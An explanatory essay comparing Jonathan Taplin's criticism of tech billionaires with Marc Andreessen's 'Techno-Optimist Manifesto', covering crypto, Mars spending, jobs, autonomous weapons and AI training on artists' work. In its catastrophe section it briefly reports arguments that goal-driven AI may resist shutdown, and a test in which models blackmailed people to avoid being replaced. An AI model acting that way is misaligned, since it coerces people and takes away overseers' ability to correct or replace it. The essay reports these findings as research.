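# Jonathan Taplin's response to Marc Andreessen's accelerationism and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

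## Who is Jonathan Taplin, and what did Andreessen's manifesto say?

Jonathan Taplin (born 1947) is an American writer and film producer who spent the later part of his career at the University of Southern California (USC), studying the internet economy. Marc Andreessen is a programmer turned venture capitalist who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Taplin thinks that Andreessen and a few other technology billionaires have too much power over how people live, and that they use it badly. Andreessen thinks that technology and free markets can solve nearly every material problem, a belief he calls techno-optimism. He also thinks that slowing down technology, especially artificial intelligence, leads to deaths. He stated this view most fully in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published on 16 October 2023. Taplin had already published most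 of his case against Andreessen by then.

### Taplin's career

Taplin began his career in music and film. According to his USC Annenberg faculty profile, *Jonathan Taplin*, he became tour manager for Bob Dylan and The Band in 1969 and produced Martin Scorsese's *Mean Streets* in 1973. Between 1974 and 1996 he produced 12 feature films and 26 hours of television documentaries. In 1984 he advised the Bass brothers, the investors who prevented a corporate raider from taking over Walt Disney Studios, and he then became vice president for media mergers and acquisitions at Merrill Lynch.

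The part of Taplin's career most relevant to his later views is Intertainer, a company he co-founded in 1996 to deliver films on demand, first over cable television and soon over broadband. *Was Movie Service's Failure a Studio Plot?*, published in the Los Angeles Times in June 2003, reported that Intertainer claimed 125,000 internet subscribers and 35,000 through the cable company Comcast by September 2002. Taplin said it could have broken even at 175,000 under its original terms, which split each $3.99 rental equally between Intertainer and the film studio. But from mid-2001, he said, the studios demanded 60% of each rental and advances of up to $2 million a year, and then began to withdraw their films. Warner's titles on the service fell from 80 to six within a year.

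Intertainer shut down and sued. Taplin said that five studios were preparing a joint service, Movielink, and wanted no competitors so that they could set the price of online films by negotiating with themselves. He called this collusion. The studios called his account a conspiracy theory and said they had built Movielink to give people a legal alternative to piracy. The US Department of Justice also investigated. Its *Justice Department Closes Antitrust Investigation into the Movielink Movies-on-Demand Joint Venture* (2004) records that officials did not find harm to competition or consumers. The two sides settled the lawsuit, according to Fox News, and Intertainer later licensed its patents and sued Apple, Google and Napster over them.

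Taplin came to his subject as an early internet entrepreneur with two patents. His later complaint about Silicon Valley is close to the one he made about Hollywood, that a handful of large firms control distribution and dictate terms to everyone else. He had money at stake when he made the complaint about Hollywood, and he did not persuade the antitrust authorities.

He then moved to USC, where his colleague Jenkins (2011) introduced him in *When Outlaws are Innovators* as the founder of the Annenberg Innovation Lab. He taught there until 2016, according to the biography in SAG-AFTRA's *Director Emeritus, USC Annenberg Innovation Lab*. In April 2017 he published *Move Fast and Break Things*, about how Facebook, Google and Amazon had, in the words of its subtitle, "cornered culture and undermined democracy". In his next book, *The End of Reality*, Taplin (2023) criticizes Andreessen, Elon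 Musk, Peter Thiel and Mark Zuckerberg, whom he calls the Technocrats, and argues that they are selling the public fantasies that distract from real problems. The publisher's description lists four fantasies: the metaverse (a shared virtual world), cryptocurrency, space travel, and transhumanism (using technology to take people beyond their natural limits). The list does not include AI as a separate fantasy, although Taplin discussed it a good deal in interviews that autumn.

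### Andreessen and his firm

As a student at the University of Illinois, Andreessen co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, then went to Silicon Valley and started Netscape. In the podcast interview *As libertarianism has radicalized, some of Silicon Valley's biggest names are turning*, Taplin told Sheffield that browsers existed before Andreessen's and that Netscape "ruled the world" for about a year, until Microsoft began including Internet Explorer with Windows for free. By then Netscape had gone public and Andreessen had made about $20 million.

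He later founded a16z with Ben Horowitz, and became nearly as well known for his essays as for his investments. Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, from the summer of 2023, singles out three: "Why Software Is Eating the World", "It's Time to Build" and "Why AI Will Save the World". His firm invests heavily in AI companies. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, written for the Midas Project, a group critical of the firm, Johnston (2026) reviewed 18 of its holdings, including AI companion apps and a company that promotes using AI to cheat in job interviews. Johnston picked the most notorious cases, so they don't represent the whole portfolio, but they do show that Andreessen has a financial stake in how freely AI develops. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs* that by June 2026 he also had a seat on the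 Pentagon's Defense Policy Board.

### The manifesto

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) consists mostly of paragraphs of one or two sentences, many of which begin with "We believe". It has a reading list of "patron saints" instead of notes. It is closer to a creed than an argument, but it does contain a chain of reasoning that starts from economic growth.

Andreessen writes that everything good is "downstream of growth", and that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He argues that only technology can be a permanent source of growth, because populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources have physical and political limits. Like economists, he measures technological progress by productivity, which is how much people can produce from a given amount of labor and materials. He concludes that more technology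 can solve any material problem, including problems caused by technology.

Andreessen argues that free markets get technology made and distributed. He takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek the point that knowledge of what people need is scattered among millions of them, so no central planner can collect it, while prices convey it automatically. He also uses the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of the value it creates. The other 98% goes to society at large, so Andreessen calls innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". That ratio doesn't show how the benefits are divided within society, and inequality of that kind is much of what worries Taplin.

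Andreessen's argument about jobs relies on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's idea that even someone who is best at everything will buy most things from others, because making them would take time away from more valuable work. Andreessen infers that a properly free market will keep employment high no matter how good machines become, and that wages will rise with productivity. He opposes a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone with no work requirement. He also writes that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels", a view sharply at odds with that of Taplin, who had written a book about three companies that he believed markets had failed to restrain.

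Technology and markets together make up what Andreessen, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Nick Land, calls the "techno-capital machine". He describes a loop. Specialization and trade bring prices down, which leaves buyers with money to spare. They spend it on other things, entrepreneurs put more people and machines to work making those things, and the process starts over from a higher level. Human wants have no end, so he sees no reason for the loop to end either. He adds the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", according to which technological advances feed on themselves and speed up further advance. This is where accelerationism comes in. Andreessen defines it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and he wants it in order to make sure that Kurzweil's law comes true. (A law that needs people to make sure of it is an odd sort of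 law, and he does not explain the point.)

The loop runs on intelligence and energy. Andreessen wants to raise everyone's energy consumption to the level of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand, using nuclear fission and eventually fusion. He thinks the planet could hold 50 billion people or more. AI supplies the intelligence. He calls it "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", after the substance that was supposed to turn base metals into gold, and says it is best thought of as "a universal problem solver".

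Andreessen's most quoted claim follows from this. He argues that AI can prevent deaths from causes as different as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so any slowing of AI means that some people die whom a faster pace would have saved. He calls those deaths "a form of murder". His reasoning about the number of deaths works if AI only saves lives. If AI can also kill people, those deaths have to be weighed against the lives saved, and he does not do this in the manifesto. He also treats holding back a cure as equivalent to killing, which many people would dispute even for a cure that already exists. Some of the coverage sharpened his words. 404 Media ran a headline calling AI "regulation" murder, whereas Andreessen wrote "deceleration", and some rules slow AI down very little.

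Near the end comes a section called "The Enemy". "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas," Andreessen writes. For six decades, he says, a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology and against life, under twelve names:

- "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects)
- "sustainability", "ESG" (environmental, social and governance standards for companies) and the UN's "Sustainable Development Goals"
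- "social responsibility" and "stakeholder capitalism"
- the "Precautionary Principle" (roughly, that a new technology should wait until there is good reason to think it safe)
- "trust and safety" (the work inside technology companies of preventing abuse, fraud and other harm on their products)
- "tech ethics" and "risk management"
- "de-growth" and "the limits of growth"

Andreessen then gives a longer list of enemies, including stagnation, central planning, bureaucracy, censorship, regulatory capture and, again, monopolies and cartels. He is harshest about the precautionary principle, which he calls "deeply immoral". He says its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power.

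Andreessen keeps to ideas in that he names no living opponent, Taplin included, but he doesn't always separate ideas from the people who hold them. He writes of credentialed experts "playing God with everyone else's lives", and he describes those who hold the bad ideas as "captured" and consumed by resentment. Trust and safety, one of the ideas he opposes, is also the ordinary job of thousands of people. He insists that techno-optimism is "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and that he is no utopian. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejected both disclaimers the day after publication. Meyer seems clearly right about the first, given how much of the text concerns planning, regulation and the state.

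### Accelerationism and e/acc

Accelerationism goes back to French philosophers of the 1970s and to a circle at the University of Warwick in England that included Nick Land. They wanted to intensify the forces of capitalism to bring about radical social change, but disagreed about whether that change would lead beyond capitalism or deeper into it. Andreessen keeps Land's vocabulary but drops most of the philosophy. He wants more and faster technology in a market economy, with people firmly in charge of it ("All the machines work for us").

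Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is more closely related to the manifesto. This online movement wants AI and markets to advance as fast as possible and opposes most AI safety rules. An anonymous Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the second also a pseudonym, explained its reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the thermodynamic theory that life arose because matter tends to rearrange itself to extract energy from its surroundings. The movement's name was partly a joke. In a March 2023 conversation with Andreessen, transcribed on diyhpl.us (2023), Jezos said the group had wanted to "troll" effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with limited resources. Many effective altruists worry that AI could cause human extinction.

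Andreessen never uses the name e/acc in the manifesto, but many readers took the text as a statement of it, with reason. The first two names in his list of patron saints are the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord, Land appears further down, and the phrase "techno-capital machine" had already come up in the March conversation. Andreessen leaves out e/acc's thermodynamic theory and argues from economics and the history of living standards, so an objection to that theory would not affect his case.

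### What came first

Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" in early June 2023. Fortune's *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023), dated 7 June, describes it as a 7,000-word attack on "doomers". In August, *Vanity Fair* ran an excerpt from Taplin's book, which went on sale on 5 September. ScheerPost published an interview with Taplin, *The Four Billionaires Who Want to Control the Universe* (2023), on 8 September, and he spoke to Sheffield later that month. The manifesto came out on 16 October. Andreessen discussed it with his partner that month in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a recording that a16z posted again on 1 January 2026.

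Taplin continued to give interviews: California Sun's *Jonathan Taplin vs. the tech billionaires* (2023), from 30 November; a February 2024 conversation with the commentator Charlie Sykes, listed as Audioboom's *Jonathan Taplin* (2024); and World That Just Might Work's *AI, Billionaires, Authoritarians, Artists* (2026), from April. All three hosts present him in connection with *The End of Reality*, and none mentions the manifesto in the published description, though that is only weak evidence about what he said on air.

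*The End of Reality* and Taplin's September interviews came before the manifesto, so they cannot be replies to it. In them Taplin was responding to Andreessen's investments in social media and cryptocurrency, and to his earlier writing that online worlds could make up for a disappointing reality. Andreessen's June essay on AI came out only three months before the book, probably too late to shape much of it. Taplin's objections still apply where the manifesto repeats Andreessen's earlier views, but they may not apply elsewhere. For example, Taplin told Sheffield in September that Andreessen "obviously" wanted a universal basic income, as did Thiel and Zuckerberg, because nobody with a job would have eight hours a day to spend in the metaverse. A few weeks later, Andreessen wrote in the manifesto that such an income "would turn people into zoo animals to be farmed by the state".

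## What does Taplin hold against Andreessen's optimism about technology?

Taplin seems never to have published a detailed reply to "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". The closest thing is his November 2023 interview on the California Sun podcast. The podcast's description of the interview calls him "a vocal critic of excessive techno-optimism". *Jonathan Taplin on our new Trumpian oligarchy* (Rupar and Benson, 2025) introduces a January 2025 interview with him about why technology billionaires were courting Donald Trump. The British paperback of his book, published in November 2025, has the same 336 pages as the 2023 hardcover, and the publisher advertises nothing new in it.

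Taplin's case against Andreessen's optimism therefore has to come from the book and from what he said and wrote around it. It is mostly about power and priorities. He objects to a few very rich men deciding which technologies everybody else gets. He says he is "not a Luddite", and he is happy for AI to read mammograms. His publisher describes the book's own program as one of "healthy growth and full employment".

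### The argument of *The End of Reality*

Taplin calls his target techno-determinism. Scholars normally use "technological determinism" for the idea that machines shape society by a logic of their own. Taplin means something close to the opposite: four men have chosen a path for the country and sold it as a bright future, and the public ignores whatever contradicts the story. His argument about them has four parts:

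1. They sell fantasies. Zuckerberg has the metaverse, where Taplin says the business plan assumes seven hours a day per user. Musk has Mars, and Thiel has a lifespan of 160 years to begin with. In interviews Taplin associates crypto mainly with Andreessen.
2. The fantasies take money and attention away from housing, the climate and mental health.
3. They depend on public money, although the men selling them claim to be libertarians.
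4. The sellers make money whether or not the promises come true.

In the book, Taplin calls the promised future "a lie". A few weeks later, in a column dated 4 October, *Why this generation of billionaire tech barons is a danger*, Taplin (2023) added AI to the list and called the whole thing "mostly hype". The later wording is easier to defend, because people are lying only if they don't believe what they say. a16z put a lot of its investors' money into crypto, which suggests that it did believe its claims.

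Reviewers liked Taplin's book and largely took his facts on trust. Publishers Weekly called it a "vigorous polemic" and found it persuasive. In Rain Taxi, Doug MacLeod credited Taplin with "displaying facts without overt judgement", although the chapter title "The Crypto Con" is itself an overt judgement.

Taplin's factual claims need more checking. For example, he links social networks to public distrust by noting that 62% of Americans were dissatisfied with the country's direction in May 2009, compared with 87% when he was writing. Both figures come from Gallup, but Gallup also recorded about 90% in October 2008, during the financial crisis, so his comparison starts from a month when dissatisfaction was unusually low.

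### "5,000 years to get good"

Taplin opens the book with Andreessen's remark that reality "has had 5,000 years to get good" and is still "woefully lacking" for most people. Andreessen concludes that "we" should build online worlds that make life wonderful for everyone, however deprived of reality they are. Taplin read the passage aloud to Sheffield in September 2023 and asked who these reality-deprived people were. He imagined billionaires promising a 7-Eleven clerk that in ten years he could stay at home and play video games all day. Taplin objects that the clerk would still have real problems, such as rent.

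The remark comes from a 2021 interview with the writer Niccolo Soldo, and Taplin's version leaves out Andreessen's comment that he didn't want to wait another 5,000 years to see whether reality would catch up. Andreessen's full argument is that improving the physical world is slow, while people could have a better virtual one soon. That is more reasonable than the position Taplin attacks, but I think Taplin's objection still holds, because Andreessen sat on the board of Facebook, which was about to rename itself Meta and bet on the metaverse. He therefore had an interest in the product he was recommending to people with few alternatives.

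Andreessen argued differently in the manifesto. It opens with a quotation about how "painfully slow" progress was for most of history, so slow that someone from ancient Sumer would have recognized the technology of Norman England. Nearly all the improvement came later. On this view, 5,000 years is a poor period to judge reality by, because reality has been improving quickly for about three centuries and could improve faster. The manifesto mentions neither crypto nor the metaverse, although Andreessen does look forward to people settling other planets. Taplin's charge of escapism therefore fits what Andreessen said in 2021 much better than it fits the manifesto.

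### The crypto boom

Taplin's most detailed example of selling a fantasy at a profit is the crypto boom of 2021 and 2022. He told Sheffield that a16z was a "crypto whale", or very large holder, with stakes in Solana, a blockchain with its own currency, and OpenSea, the largest market for NFTs (digital certificates of ownership, usually of an image). In late 2021 bitcoin was about $60,000 and a few holders owned most of it. Celebrities then advertised crypto so heavily that the advertising business called the 2022 Super Bowl the "Crypto Bowl". The whales sold to small investors at $60,000, and by May the price was $19,000. "It was a classic pyramid scheme and it's never come back," Taplin said.

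Taplin was roughly right about the crash. Bitcoin peaked near $69,000 in November 2021 and fell below $20,000 in June 2022, a month later than he said. It was at about $26,000 when he spoke, so his claim that it had "never come back" was true at the time. But Bitcoin passed its old peak in March 2024 and reached $100,000 that December. Anyone who had bought at $60,000 and held on was then well ahead, though plenty of people will have sold at a loss before that. NFTs did not recover in the same way, but Taplin exaggerated when he told ScheerPost that you probably couldn't give away a Bored Ape, the best-known kind of NFT. They were still selling for tens of thousands of dollars each.

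Taplin makes bigger errors about Andreessen's role. He told ScheerPost that Andreessen founded OpenSea, and told Sheffield that Andreessen owned it. Devin Finzer and Alex Atallah founded the company, and a16z led two of its investment rounds in 2021. Taplin also said a16z joined Thiel in Facebook's earliest funding round, but Thiel invested in 2004 and a16z did not exist until 2009.

The link between a16z and the advertising is weak too. The commercials with Matt Damon and Tom Brady were for Crypto.com and FTX, and a16z had backed neither company. It had backed Coinbase, which bought its own Super Bowl ad. Taplin did not cite any instance of a16z selling coins at the top of the market. The firm announced a new $4.5 billion crypto fund in May 2022, when by his account the whales had already cashed out.

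Taplin's figures on who owned the coins are also shaky. He writes in the book that 2% of accounts hold 95% of all bitcoin, but in the interview he puts the share at 90%. Both figures count accounts rather than people, and an exchange can keep millions of customers' coins in a handful of accounts. Sheffield's term, "pump and dump", fits Taplin's story better than "pyramid scheme". In a pump and dump, holders talk up an asset and then sell it to latecomers, while in a pyramid scheme each layer of recruits pays the layer above.

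The remaining point is about incentives, and it seems to me a good one. A venture firm can buy tokens early and cheaply, and can often sell them before anyone knows whether the product works. In the meantime it collects fees on its investors' money. The $4.5 billion fund is evidence against the claim that whales were selling out, but it supports the claim that a16z could earn money from crypto even if crypto failed.

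The same claim is much weaker when applied to the metaverse, because Zuckerberg's own company paid for the fantasy he sold. Meta's headset division lost about $16 billion in 2023 and nearly $18 billion in 2024.

### Mars and public money

Taplin writes that the four projects will need tens of trillions of dollars over two decades, "mostly public". Mars accounts for most of the public money, at $10 trillion, but Taplin is inconsistent about what that would buy. On ScheerPost he said it would move "about 20 people", which is $500 billion each. Later the same month, he told Sheffield it would move 100. His own summary of the book gives the figure as Musk's estimate for a first colony and also mentions a plan to put a million people on Mars, which would come to $10 million each if the sum covered them all. Musk did use the number, but in 2019 he gave it as the top of a range that began at $100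 billion, for the cost of a self-sustaining city.

NASA's whole budget is about $25 billion a year, so it would take 400 years to spend $10 trillion. Congress has never come close to approving such a sum. Most of the money that Taplin says Mars would take from housing and climate was therefore never going to be spent on Mars.

Taplin also gets some of the science wrong. He said that radiation on Mars would give people cancer within five minutes (ten, in the other interview). Based on measurements by NASA's Curiosity rover, a round trip with a long stay would raise a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer by around five percentage points. He also said that settlers would have to bring all their oxygen, but NASA had already made some on Mars from the local carbon dioxide, though only 122 grams. These errors don't make a Mars colony a good use of public money, and Taplin's point that rovers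 already do the research cheaply is fair.

Taplin's claim that these libertarians rely on the state is better supported, at least for Musk. NASA contracts kept SpaceX alive in its early years. But he overstates this too. He said that NASA was SpaceX's only customer, but the company also launches commercial satellites and sells internet access to households. He told Sheffield that Tesla made a profit rather than breaking even because it sold $3 billion a year in emissions credits to other carmakers. In 2022, Tesla reported about $1.8 billion from credits and a net profit of more than $12 billion.

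The charge fits Andreessen less well, because his social media and crypto investments ran on private money. Taplin does say that Andreessen is deep into military technology, where the government is the main buyer. He also points to the law that shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Fox News paid a voting machine company more than $780 million to settle a libel suit, he says, while Facebook and Twitter carried more of the same lies and paid nothing. That protection is a valuable favor from the state to an early investor in social media, but it isn't the trillions of public money that the book warns about.

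### Four men, one program?

Robert Scheer, who interviewed Taplin for ScheerPost, agreed with most of the book but kept asking why it was only about Musk, Zuckerberg, Andreessen and Thiel. He pointed out that Jeff Bezos owned the Washington Post and had defense contracts, Bill Gates had tried to build a monopoly, and Henry Ford had sold dreams too. Taplin answered that John D. Rockefeller had a monopoly but never had Musk's power over what people hear. He said that most Americans accepted the same facts when the broadcaster Walter Cronkite read the news in 1968, and that social media had ended that. This is a good answer about Musk and Zuckerberg but a weaker one about Andreessen and Thiel, who invested in the platforms but did not run them.

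Taplin argues that the four belong together because they form "a kind of interlocking directorate", investing in one another's companies and sitting on their boards. The claim has some basis. Andreessen joined Facebook's board in 2008, Thiel sat on it until 2022, and a16z put $400 million into Musk's purchase of Twitter that same year.

Andreessen's ideas overlap less with Thiel's and Musk's than his investments do. Thiel's 2014 essay "Competition Is for Losers" (Taplin misquotes the last word as "suckers") defended monopoly, while Andreessen lists monopolies among his enemies in the manifesto. Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, but Andreessen thinks slowing AI leads to deaths. Taplin himself told Scheer that Musk was one of the few people urging restraint on China.

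Calling them technocrats doesn't help Taplin's argument. In the book and the October column, he wrongly says that Musk's grandfather Joshua Haldeman founded the technocracy movement in the 1930s. Howard Scott, an American, founded it, and Haldeman led the Canadian branch. Taplin came closer when he told Sheffield that Haldeman was "running" it in Canada. The movement wanted engineers to replace the price system and allocate goods themselves, which is the kind of central planning that Andreessen detests.

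Taplin gave Sheffield a more plausible account of what connects the four men. He said they prosper as long as tax and antitrust law stay the same, so they want "stasis" in politics even as they promote a vision of the future. They can share that interest without having a common plan, and Bezos would share it too. For most purposes I would treat the book as four separate cases, with the one against Andreessen resting mainly on crypto and social media.

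### The reply from growth

Andreessen seems never to have answered Taplin by name. His general answer to critics of this kind is that growth and markets lift people out of poverty, and others have defended it. In Faster, Please!'s *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, James Pethokoukis blamed the hostile coverage on journalists raised on "silly tales of 'late capitalism'". He interviewed Andreessen that November, but the interview was not a hard test of Andreessen's views, since Pethokoukis wrote in Faster, Please!'s *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had yet to find a word of the manifesto he disagreed with. The economics writer Noah Smith also endorsed the manifesto, with a couple of disagreements, in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*. Andreessen was making much the same case in June 2026,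 when *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026) discussed his view that common fears of technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity.

The optimists are largely right about the history. By the World Bank's measure, more than a third of humanity lived in extreme poverty in 1990 and about a tenth does now, mostly because of growth in Asia. But Taplin isn't against growth, and he can accept this record while still questioning what Bored Ape NFTs contributed. His complaint is also about wages and wealth in the United States, and total growth there doesn't show who gained.

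Taplin and Andreessen disagree mainly about who should choose what to invest in. Taplin wants society to set its "collective investment priorities", while Andreessen thinks no planner knows enough to do so. Taplin's best example is housing, though it supports both sides. Los Angeles voters approved $1.2 billion in bonds to house the homeless, he writes, and the city got 8,091 units at an average of $596,846 each. ICON, a startup in Austin, showed that it could print a small concrete house in under 24 hours for $4,000. Taplin gave Sheffield a figure of $60,000, and neither figure seems to include land, which the city has to pay for. Even at $50,000 a house, he calculates, the bond money plus another $1 billion would have paid for the 40,000 homes the city needs.

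In Taplin's example, the public program failed through what he calls a "braindead" process, and the hope comes from a private company with a new machine. Andreessen could have used the same example to support his optimism. Taplin would reply that the machine exists and Los Angeles still hasn't bought it, which is true, but that is a criticism of the city rather than of Andreessen's optimism about technology.

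## Why does Taplin want AI regulated rather than accelerated?

Taplin thinks AI companies will go as far and as fast as they can unless somebody stops them. He worries about lost jobs, armed robots, unpaid artists and floods of political lies. He also worries about machines taking over, though he says less about that. He made most of these arguments in September and early October 2023, before the manifesto came out.

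Andreessen had already addressed nearly all of these concerns, without mentioning Taplin. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June, Andreessen (2023) discussed five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He rejected the first four and accepted the fifth. In response to the fifth, he argued that existing law already covers most crimes people could commit with AI, and that governments should use AI to defend against them.

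Taplin is much clearer about the harms than about the rules he wants. In 2023 he wanted the government to break up Google, Facebook and Twitter, and AI companies to pay the authors whose books they train on, but he said little about what an AI law should require.

### Catastrophe

Taplin told Sheffield that AI might get so much smarter than people that it "makes its own moves to dominate the world". He did not explain how this would happen, but pointed to the scientists who took the possibility seriously enough to sign the March 2023 letter asking for a pause. He added that the pause never happened.

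Many AI researchers take the risk of catastrophe seriously. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, found in 2022 that the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. It repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 respondents, and the median was still 5%. Only about 15% of the people contacted for the 2023 survey replied, and people who build AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects on the world.

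Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is math and code that people own and control. He says it has no goals and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He asks what observation could prove people who believe in this threat wrong, and compares them to an apocalypse cult.

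Taplin has not answered this in any detail, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others argued long before Andreessen wrote that an AI need not be alive to be dangerous. A system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so it may seek resources and resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. Companies now sell AI agents that work toward an assigned goal over many steps, so it is hard to defend the claim that AI "doesn't have goals" in this sense.

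Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis was fairer, and researchers have since done some testing. In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, and many of them resorted to blackmail when it was the only way to avoid being replaced. The scenarios were contrived, and blackmail in a simulation is far less than human extinction, but the result still counts against Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster.

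Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, noticed a different problem. Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor with infinite patience and compassion, but a few pages later he says that AI is only code and wants nothing. Jacobs rejects this argument that AI won't kill everyone, though he agrees with the conclusion because he sees no plausible way for it to happen.

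### Jobs and a basic income

Taplin expects AI and robots to take most jobs. He told Sheffield that the head of OpenAI had admitted this, and that the government would then have to give everybody money. His objection is only partly economic. He pictures people at home with nothing better to do than pretend to be Tony Stark, and he has used the Greek philosopher Epicurus to argue that they would lose things a good life needs. Epicurus is an awkward source for a defense of employment, since he advised his followers to avoid business and politics and live quietly among friends.

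Andreessen thinks the jobs won't disappear. He accuses people like Taplin of the lump of labor fallacy, the mistake of assuming that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is lost to people. He argues, as he later did in the manifesto, that cheaper goods free up money for other things, which somebody has to make. He also argues that workers who use the new machines produce more per hour, so employers compete for them and wages rise. Even if AI could do all existing work, he says, prices would fall almost to zero, demand would explode, and entrepreneurs would hire "as many people and AI as they could".

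The weak point is that last phrase. If an AI can do an hour of legal work for $2, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than $2 for the same work. Everyone could have a job and still not earn enough to live on. Andreessen would say that $2 will buy a great deal once everything is nearly free. That may be true of software and perhaps of food, but it is much less likely to be true of land, and Taplin's 7-Eleven clerk is worried about rent. Taplin does not make this objection himself. It is closer to the view of the economist Anton Korinek, who told the New York Times in February 2026 that with artificial general intelligence "labor itself becomes optional for the economy".

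So far, employment figures seem to support Andreessen more than Taplin. *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history,’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a May 2026 essay by David George, a partner at a16z. George points out that farm machinery eliminated about a third of American jobs in the early 20th century, and that the workers moved to factories, offices and hospitals. He says spreadsheets eliminated about a million bookkeeping jobs and created about 1.5 million financial analyst jobs. He also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper in which more than 90% of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years.

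Lichtenberg notes that George's firm makes money when companies adopt AI, but the studies are real. The exception is a Stanford study, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to others after ChatGPT came out. Earlier changes are also a weaker guide if this one is faster. OpenAI tested AI on office tasks that take people seven hours on average, and on a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges preferred the newest models' work 83% of the time.

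Taplin now emphasizes the loss of entry-level jobs, which fits the Stanford result. In March 2026, in ScheerPost's *Techno‑Authoritarianism, Counterculture, and the Crisis of American Power*, he predicted that these jobs would vanish. He said that public relations firms that once had 120 employees now need ten, eight to find clients and two to run the AI. He didn't name a firm, and the studies don't show cuts nearly that large across the economy.

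Taplin also proposed a new remedy, a 2% tax on the net worth of the major technology companies. The money would go into a fund like the one Alaska built from its oil revenue, and the fund would pay every American a dividend, because the companies' wealth comes from everyone's data. If the companies have a combined worth of $20 trillion, the tax would raise $400 billion a year, or about $1,200 a person if the government paid it all out. If the fund instead invested the money and paid out part of the returns, as Alaska's does, the dividend would start at about $60 a person and grow with the fund.

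Such a dividend would be a small universal basic income, which Taplin had treated in 2023 as the billionaires' idea. He can argue that a share in the profits differs from an allowance that keeps people quiet, but by 2026 he was closer than Andreessen to the OpenAI position he had mocked.

Andreessen sees no need to share the profits because he thinks competition will do it. He argues that the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to as many people as possible, so everyone ends up with it, as happened with cars and phones. That is why billions of people can use a search engine for free, but it doesn't give them any ownership of the company. Taplin's dividend is meant to fill that gap.

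### Weapons that choose when to fire

According to Taplin, Andreessen imagines wars in which no humans die, because drones and "killer robots" do the fighting and AI decides when to fire. Taplin told Sheffield that in every test such robots had failed to distinguish a man with a broom from a man with a long gun at 100 yards. He also said nearly every country except Russia and the United States wanted to ban them.

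In June, Andreessen had made the milder prediction that AI would reduce deaths in war by advising commanders and political leaders, who would still make the decisions. He wrote that they now make terrible decisions because they are under pressure and have little information. Jacobs replied in his notes that countries at war often kill large numbers of people because they want to, and that better advice would help them do it.

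Taplin's broom example works only while the machines are bad at telling brooms from rifles. If they become better at it than a frightened 19-year-old, the example becomes an argument for using them. Two other objections, neither of them Taplin's, would still apply if the machines improved. Nobody can put a robot on trial for shooting the wrong person, and a government may start wars more readily when its own soldiers stay home. Taplin also oversimplified who opposes a ban, since India and Israel resisted a treaty too.

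By March 2026 Taplin had added surveillance to this complaint. He told ScheerPost that Palantir, which sells data analysis to governments, wants AI to watch every security camera in the world, and that AI could use the footage to identify faces and flag political opponents. Andreessen fears government control of speech, so he has reason to worry about this surveillance too, but he does not discuss it in the June essay.

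### Paying artists

In March 2023 Taplin and T Bone Burnett, a musician and record producer, made the artists' case in the Washington Post. That October, Taplin praised the 10,000 people who had signed an Authors Guild letter asking AI companies to pay for training on their books. He described them as part of the same "resistance movement" as the picketers outside the Hollywood studios.

The economist Dean Baker replied to the Post article that copyright is only one way to pay creators. He has long proposed giving each adult a tax credit of about $100 to spend on artists of their choice, whose new work anybody could then copy for free. Taplin could accept much of this, because his main complaint is that artists can't live on their work. He told ScheerPost that they become "advertising shills" instead, and said Snoop Dogg makes 80% to 90% of his income from ads. But a tax credit would not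 let writers stop their books from being used to train AI, and the Authors Guild had asked for consent as well as money.

Andreessen expects a "golden age" in which AI lets artists work faster and at greater scale, but he doesn't say who will pay them. Jacobs asked whether the world has a shortage of songs and pictures. Taplin complained in 2026 that AI "slop" floods Spotify, which suggests that he would ask the same question.

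Taplin also said in 2026 that AI companies take in every film, song and photo and "artists get nothing". That was no longer quite right, because in September 2025 Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated copies. But the judge had ruled that training on books the company had bought was lawful, so the settlement does not establish the right to payment that Taplin wants.

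### Liability and "trust and safety"

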